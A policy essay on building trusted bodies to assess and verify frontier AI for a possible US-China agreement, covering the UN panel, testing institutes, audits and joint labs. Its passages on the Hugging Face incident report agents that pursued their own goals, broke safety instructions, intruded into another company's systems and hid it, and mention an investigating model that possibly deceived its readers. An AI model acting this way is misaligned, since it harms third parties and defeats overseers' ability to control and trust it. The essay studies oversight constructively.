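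According to the summary on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* page, the members used both companies' disclosures, METR's independent investigation and wider research. They kept three questions apart:

- *What happened?* Agents with conflicting goals, the ability to pursue them and an environment that let them do so came together in a real system.
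- *Why?* The immediate lesson is that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices. The graver concern is that present training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it.
- *What might follow?* The same mechanisms could cause worse harm in more capable agents, but the members give no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's members neither predict disaster nor treat the uncertainty as evidence that humans will stay in control. Alarmed and sceptical governments could both accept that statement.

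The explanation of the causes is easier to dispute. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do. They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate routes to it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think the panel should have focused on the company's liability, which the law already has tools to address. They also dislike the brief's wording, such as its description of agents that "willingly" gave up a reward for the good of the group.

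Which explanation is right affects what a treaty should contain. If the cause was carelessness at one company, security standards and liability may be enough. If ordinary training produces such behaviour, every developer has the problem, and states might have to restrict how developers train agents. One incident can't settle this, though 80,000 Hours mentions disclosures by two other laboratories, which makes one company's carelessness a less complete explanation. The critics are right to object to words like "willingly", although the objection doesn't change the fact that the agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel would lose nothing by leaving such words out, and a government looking for a reason to reject the brief could cite them if they stayed in.

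The UN's own news service also misreported the brief, announcing that the panel "calls for stronger safeguards". The brief makes no recommendations and only reviews methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In China, Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reported the findings without disputing them, a small sign that a panel with Chinese members and a Canadian co-chair can reach Chinese officials. In Washington the brief had no visible effect, and President Trump rejected international control of AI the next day.

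### Why one body may not be enough

In July 2024, before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how to organise such assessments. Pouget and colleagues concluded after the workshop that no single institution could meet every requirement, because the requirements conflict. Including every government wins political support but takes time. Covering every subject that governments care about reduces depth and coherence. Insisting on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but excludes companies' latest data.

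They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, much as in the IPCC. A separate body of independent scientists would report at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI. The two bodies would share some staff and advisers, but neither report would have to wait for the other. They considered three hosts for the second report and found a serious weakness in each. The network of AI safety institutes left out most of the world, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development would have trouble including China as an equal, and the International Science Council had uncertain funding.

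The UN didn't follow this plan. Its panel is independent, reports yearly and gives a lot of space to advanced AI, so it resembles the second report more than the first. Pouget and colleagues had warned that with such a panel the UN would lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments and might still dilute the work on risk. The nearest precedent they discuss is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but don't approve. They thought this arrangement worked because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions, neither of which is true of AI.

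AI has two fast, independent assessments but no slow one that governments negotiate. The fast, independent kind is probably more useful for most purposes. A treaty between the United States and China needs a negotiated assessment, but only of a few findings and only between those two governments. The United States voted against the UN panel and China voted for it, so the official dialogue between them would be a more natural place to commission a short assessment, with equal numbers of scientists from each side and a text that both governments approve.

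### Signs that a body is working

Press coverage and votes in the General Assembly measure attention. Acceptance is harder to observe, but a planner can look for several things:

| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| Rival delegations rely on the same finding | Search their statements and draft texts for it |
| A government changes its position after a finding it disliked | Compare its proposals before and after |
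| Stated confidence is accurate | About nine in ten of the claims made with 90% confidence should hold up |
| The result doesn't depend on who sits on the panel | Give the same evidence to a second team and compare conclusions |
| Companies and governments supply data on request | Publish each request and each refusal |
| The body corrects its mistakes | Count corrections, and how long each took |

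A body can pass all these tests and still have no effect if no decision depends on its findings. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, based on reports from expert panels. The UN panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue, which has no power to regulate or enforce and next meets in May 2027. An AI agreement could include a duty like the Protocol's, with a much shorter interval, so that the parties must vote on the compute limit each time there is a new estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient.

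### When there is nothing to assess

The IPCC had a great deal of data to review when it started. Scientists had measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and weather stations had kept records for much longer. Much of the equivalent data about AI belongs to companies, and some of it doesn't exist.

If forty experts met to review how well inspectors can find a hidden cluster of 500 chips, they would have no blind trial to draw on and could only report that nobody knows. Where studies exist, as on how fast algorithms improve, a panel can state the range of estimates, but only new training runs can narrow it. Pooling old studies helps less than it seems to. Averaging four independent estimates halves the random error, but if all four rely on one developer's figures, any mistake in those figures remains in the average.

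A panel can still help by describing the missing measurement precisely enough for someone to carry it out. A useful entry in a list of evidence gaps would give the sizes of the clusters to hide, the number of trials, the error that negotiators can tolerate, and the governments whose permission the inspectors need, rather than just saying that more research on detection is needed. If American and Chinese members agree on that description before anyone has a result, each government will find it harder to reject the result later.

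## Setting up bodies that test models and build verification tools

Once American and Chinese scientists have agreed what to measure, they will need bodies to test models and build inspection equipment. Such a body needs compute, legal access to models and data centres, and engineers as good as the companies' own. It also needs funders with no stake in the results, clear rules on secrecy and publication, and enough standing abroad for a rival government to take it seriously. No existing body seems to have all of these.

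### Getting in

Most testers rely on developers agreeing to give them access. Britain's AI Security Institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, its parent science ministry. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, was called CAISI until President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact in government, working through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

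A company can leave a voluntary agreement when the results become awkward, but under the AI Act the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including the source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the Commission also appointed 60 independent experts in June. But the Commission's power to inspect American models doesn't help anyone inspect Chinese ones.

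Data centres need separate legislation. When the United States implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress let inspectors with a warrant enter a company's plant without its consent, but it also let the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds. An American law on AI inspections would probably contain the same exemption, and China would probably copy it.

Even willing companies rarely give evaluators full access. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own interface has to reveal the test questions, which makes them much less useful for later tests. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a report by Andrew Trask of the non-profit OpenMined and 29 co-authors, who know of no case in which a frontier developer has done this to protect a benchmark. They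 instead ran a "double-blind" evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, designed to keep the questions secret from Google and the weights secret from the testers. The model was small, and the arrangement still requires some trust. It is nonetheless one of the year's more promising developments for a treaty, because a Chinese institute could in principle test an American model with secret questions without either side revealing much to the other.

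### Budgets, and who gives the orders

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. DSIT gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. If inflation is 3%, the 2029/30 budget would buy about a fifth less than the 2025/26 budget, while the models the institute has to test keep improving.

Estimates for CAISI are lower and vary. NIST (2026), its parent agency, puts the budget at $11 million and wants $28 million for 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the government's AI plan. Representative Jay Obernolte said it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

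CAISI may have worse problems than money. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. In May the Department of Commerce took details of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports of the ban. An institute that can test models but not publish the results may still be useful to its own government, but it is of no use to foreign governments.

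CAISI's purpose also makes its evaluations harder for rival countries to trust. In its budget request, NIST promises that the extra money will advance "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that found them behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The measurements may have been good, but a Chinese official who had read the budget request could dismiss them without looking at them.

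METR, the non-profit evaluator behind the time-horizon estimates, is well funded but has no legal powers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, more than six times CAISI's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years. Its donors and staff also attract suspicion at home. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had been criticized for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

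Protecting secrets is another weak point for small organisations. Attackers broke into an exposed application at METR, stole a key to AI models and ran up a $600,000 bill over three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR's staff didn't notice because their experiments normally use a lot of computing. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A body that held both American and Chinese secrets would face much more skilled attackers.

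### China's counterpart and the network of institutes

China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of leading Chinese institutions presented in Paris in February 2025. This coalition represents China abroad, and its members, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do the testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, has published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities.

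The Chinese state has a power that Britain lacks. Since 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those assessments deal largely with content, including political content, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A treaty partner would want to know whether the same officials could order tests for such dangerous capabilities, and whether anyone outside China would see the results.

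In San Francisco in November 2024, nine national governments and the European Union founded an international network of AI safety institutes, which has since dropped "safety" from its name. China isn't a member. For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which didn't require Meta's permission because the model's weights are public. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. Much of what the testers learned was about method, such as how much a score changes when one team allows more attempts than another. This matters because two governments that disagree about a score need to know whether the model or the test settings caused the difference.

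The two largest institutes have also tested a model before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on OpenAI's o1 in which each institute described its own methods and results for software and AI development, so readers can compare the two teams. However, the institutes belong to close allies that already had reason to believe each other, and they had the developer's consent.

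| Body | Money | How it gets access | What might put off a rival government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | Agreements with developers | Britain is a close ally of the United States |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | $11 million, with $28 million requested | Voluntary agreements | Its stated purpose, and the halt to publication |
| European Commission's AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | Legal power, backed by fines | New powers with almost no record |
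| China AI Safety and Development Association | Unclear | Through its members | Unclear independence from the state |
| METR | About $71 million committed in six months | Contracts and invitations | No powers, and staff with friends at the companies |

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, both non-profits, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the investigation along with the findings, so readers can check what each party controlled.

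| Part of the inquiry | Terms | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | None | METR, as a standing policy |
| Model use | About $400,000 in free credits | OpenAI paid |
| Time on site | Two days planned, six in the end | OpenAI, which invited the team back twice |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, which left out how training produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI investigated itself | Both sides agreed |
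| Evidence | About 285 transcripts at first, about 1,300 by the end | OpenAI supplied them, partly at METR's request |
| Main model involved | Not available, according to OpenAI even to its own researchers | OpenAI |
| Published text | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | Mostly OpenAI |

METR estimates that it used $400,000 in credits. It received no cash, and the sum is tiny for OpenAI, so bribery isn't a reasonable concern. The credits matter because the investigation relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three people had far too much material to read, so they had AI agents running on Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR reports that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that the team couldn't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI also limited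 how fast the agents could work. It raised the limit tenfold when the investigators asked, but it could have refused.

Using another company's model would have avoided this, but OpenAI would have had to send its private records to a competitor. It would be better for the investigators to bring a model with published weights and run it on machines they control inside the company's building. Running an inquiry of this size every month would cost $4.8 million a year in model use, more than two-fifths of CAISI's budget, so most evaluators could not currently pay for it themselves.

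METR tested whether it had received the relevant records. The team drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. Other inspectors should copy this technique, but it works better against careless omissions than deliberate ones, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

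The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. An evaluator can refuse a fee fairly easily, but it still depends on companies to invite it back, and only a legal right of access would remove that dependence.

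The findings are still useful. Many of them are embarrassing to OpenAI, and a foreign government can reasonably believe those because the company could have cut them and didn't, though it has less reason to believe the reassuring ones. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained the main model. The inquiry did not examine whether ordinary training produces such behaviour or whether OpenAI was just careless, which is the most important question for a treaty. A treaty body would need the right to ask that question whether or not the company agreed.

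The terms of such work vary. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In both that assessment and the Hugging Face inquiry, the evaluators could at least state whether anything important was missing. Every evaluator should insist on being able to state this, since a company can't easily object without looking guilty.

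### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and rules out anyone who holds shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

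*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

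The criticism of METR's authority is correct, and the bank comparison oversells the arrangement, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The criticism is less fair to METR itself, which has been more modest about its role than the companies it works with. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The complaint about social ties is harder to act on. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence, and fixing one can worsen the other. Banning everyone with friends at the companies would make the team more independent, but would leave it without the knowledge of where to look. It seems better to ban evaluators from holding shares in the companies or negotiating jobs with them,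 require everyone to disclose personal relationships, and include some people from other fields and countries.

OpenAI made a similar promise but has so far delivered less of it. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

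### How far the new audit schemes bind

The White House accord of 29 September includes a promise to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord set no dates, but in December its six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on some. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Minimum internal standards for safety controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each board should aim to review compliance by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

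California has gone somewhat further. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the state has until January 2028 to certify them. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes these as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because it didn't want a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

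Both laws mainly concern who may audit. Illinois has the stronger duty. Under a law signed in July, its largest frontier developers must have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

In most of these schemes, the company seems free to pick its auditor. Suppose five auditors are available, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If a neutral body assigns one at random, the model passes 20% of the time. If the company can quietly consult all five and publish the most favourable verdict, and the auditors' errors are independent, the model passes 67% of the time, even if nobody is corrupt.

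Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and collect fees from companies that opt in. A company could presumably stay out, which is a serious gap. The government would also oversee the clearinghouse directly, and Garcia and Siegel Singh note that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. What happened to CAISI in 2026 could happen to the clearinghouse too.

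| Route | How far it binds | Who chooses the auditor | Could Beijing rely on the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | No |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Company pledges and contracts | The company | Mainly on findings the company dislikes |
| California's two laws | Legal rules for auditors | Probably the company, from those the state approves | Not for a treaty limit, since the audits concern state law |
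| Illinois's law | Compulsory yearly audit | Probably the company | Partly, if it could read the full report |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Opt-in | The clearinghouse | More than the others, but Washington would oversee it |

There is a precedent for making such results acceptable abroad. For more than a decade, China wouldn't let American regulators inspect the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges, and in August 2022 Beijing gave in. Washington accepted private audits done in China once its own inspectors could choose which audits to examine, read the files without redactions and interview staff.

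An AI agreement could use the same arrangement, with national auditors doing the routine work and the other side's inspectors re-examining a few cases they choose. However, a frontier model is more sensitive than a listed company's accounts, and Washington had very strong leverage. Access to each other's markets for AI services might provide comparable leverage, although American and Chinese companies sell fewer of those services to each other than they once hoped.

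### Paying for verification tools

Far more money seems to go into testing models than into building equipment for inspectors. The projects described earlier, such as Amodo's pilot and Lucid Computing's testbed, are small. Britain funds some related work through ARIA, its agency for high-risk research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with £59 million, but it funds work on mathematical guarantees about AI systems, not tools for checking data centres. ARIA considers it good stewardship to redirect money when projects don't work out, which suits a field where most prototypes will fail. AI verification has nothing comparable to American spending on seismology after 1960, which was about $18 million a year, or roughly $200 million in today's money.

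A useful laboratory would cost much less than that. Forty engineers at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $20 million a year. Renting 1,000 H100-class chips all year at $2 per chip-hour would add $17.5 million. Premises and travel would bring the total to a little over $40 million, about half of what Britain spends on its institute.

Philanthropists can fund the first prototypes faster than governments can, as METR's fundraising suggests. But the US and Chinese governments should split the cost of the decisive trials equally, because China would distrust a tool that only Americans had financed and tested. Each government should also be able to send engineers to attack the equipment.

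### One large project or many linked bodies

The idea of a joint research body goes back to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and ten co-authors. The paper describes four possible institutions. One of them, the AI Safety Project, would bring leading researchers together and give them compute and model access that few of them have elsewhere. It would be modeled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. The paper warns that the project might pull safety researchers away from the companies building dangerous models, and that developers might refuse it access for security or commercial reasons.

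Those difficulties have probably grown since 2023, as the models have become more valuable and more useful to an attacker. The history of big joint projects also suggests that progress would be slow. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed an international fusion project in 1985. The parties, which by then included China, signed the agreement for the ITER reactor in 2006, and research there is expected to start in 2034. ITER does show that Washington, Moscow and Beijing can share an expensive laboratory through years of very bad relations, perhaps because fusion power has always been decades away from practical use.

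Linking national institutes is quicker than creating a new body because the institutes already exist, and each can keep its own secrets and answer to its own government. But while allies would accept results from a network of allies, other countries might not, and adding China would mean sharing methods that some members consider sensitive. The network also couldn't make a member publish. CAISI's government told it to stop publishing, even though the country had founded the network and CAISI's agreements were still in place.

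ABACC, the joint agency that Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991 after both had run secretive nuclear programmes, is a smaller precedent that may fit better than either. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, and most of them work for their own countries' nuclear bodies the rest of the time. Both governments had already decided to end their rivalry, and neither had a bomb, so the agency was confirming an existing peace.

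A joint American and Chinese body could also start small, with borrowed staff, and work only on verification tools. It would need only ordinary chips and harmless models, so no company would have to hand over its weights. The work calls for network and hardware engineers, so it would take few safety researchers away from the companies. National institutes can keep testing models until the two sides have some practice working together. People who expect dangerous models within a year or two may be right that this is too slow, but a large project would take even longer.

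### First steps

The cheapest steps don't need a treaty, or even a friendly mood between Washington and Beijing:

1. Evaluators and companies agree on a standard contract before the next incident. The investigators choose the questions, bring their own computing, and publish a statement on what the company removed.
2. Governments give their institutes a legal right to test and publish, a director with a fixed term, and a compute budget that no developer pays for.
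3. A public funder opens a testbed for inspection equipment and pays teams from several countries to break it.
4. An American or British institute and a Chinese laboratory run the same harmless test on one American and one Chinese model with published weights, then exchange full logs. Singapore would be a sensible host, since it belongs to the network and has already brought scientists from both sides together.
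5. Each side sends a few people to watch the other repeat the test.
6. The two governments set up the joint tools laboratory, with equal money and equal numbers of staff.
7. A treaty gives inspectors the right to enter data centres with the tools that have passed.

The first four could start within months, and none depends on the one before it. If the fourth fails because neither government will let its people exchange logs on a harmless test, planners will have learned with little effort that the sixth is not feasible for now.

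### Signs of capture or starvation

A captured body serves the company or government it is supposed to check, while a starved one tries to do its job but lacks the information to do it well. The two can look alike from outside because both produce bland reports, and many of the warning signs have innocent explanations.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Publication stops or slows | The findings would help attackers | A count of completed but unpublished tests |
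| A director leaves suddenly | Personal reasons | The written grounds for dismissal |
| Access is narrower than for the previous model | New security rules | The terms of access for each model, side by side |
| Testers get fewer days before release | A rushed launch | The dates when access began and the model came out |
| One company supplies most of the compute | Its models are the best tool for the job | The share of resources from each developer |
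| Many staff leave for companies they have tested | Better pay | Numbers each year, and a waiting period |
| No report has ever delayed a release | The models were safe | Results on models with deliberately planted faults |

Planted faults are the most useful check on testers. A developer or a second institute prepares a model with a known dangerous ability or a hidden flaw and mixes it in with ordinary ones. If the testers miss it even with full access, they lack skill. If they find it with full access but miss it under their usual terms, those terms give them too little access. If they find it but leave it out of their report, somebody has captured them.

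Rival governments could each supply a few of these models to the other's institute. Even without a test, CAISI would have failed on the first row of the table in June 2026 and on the second in April. An institute that loses its access or its right to publish should at least be able to announce the loss, so its founding law should require it to do so within days.
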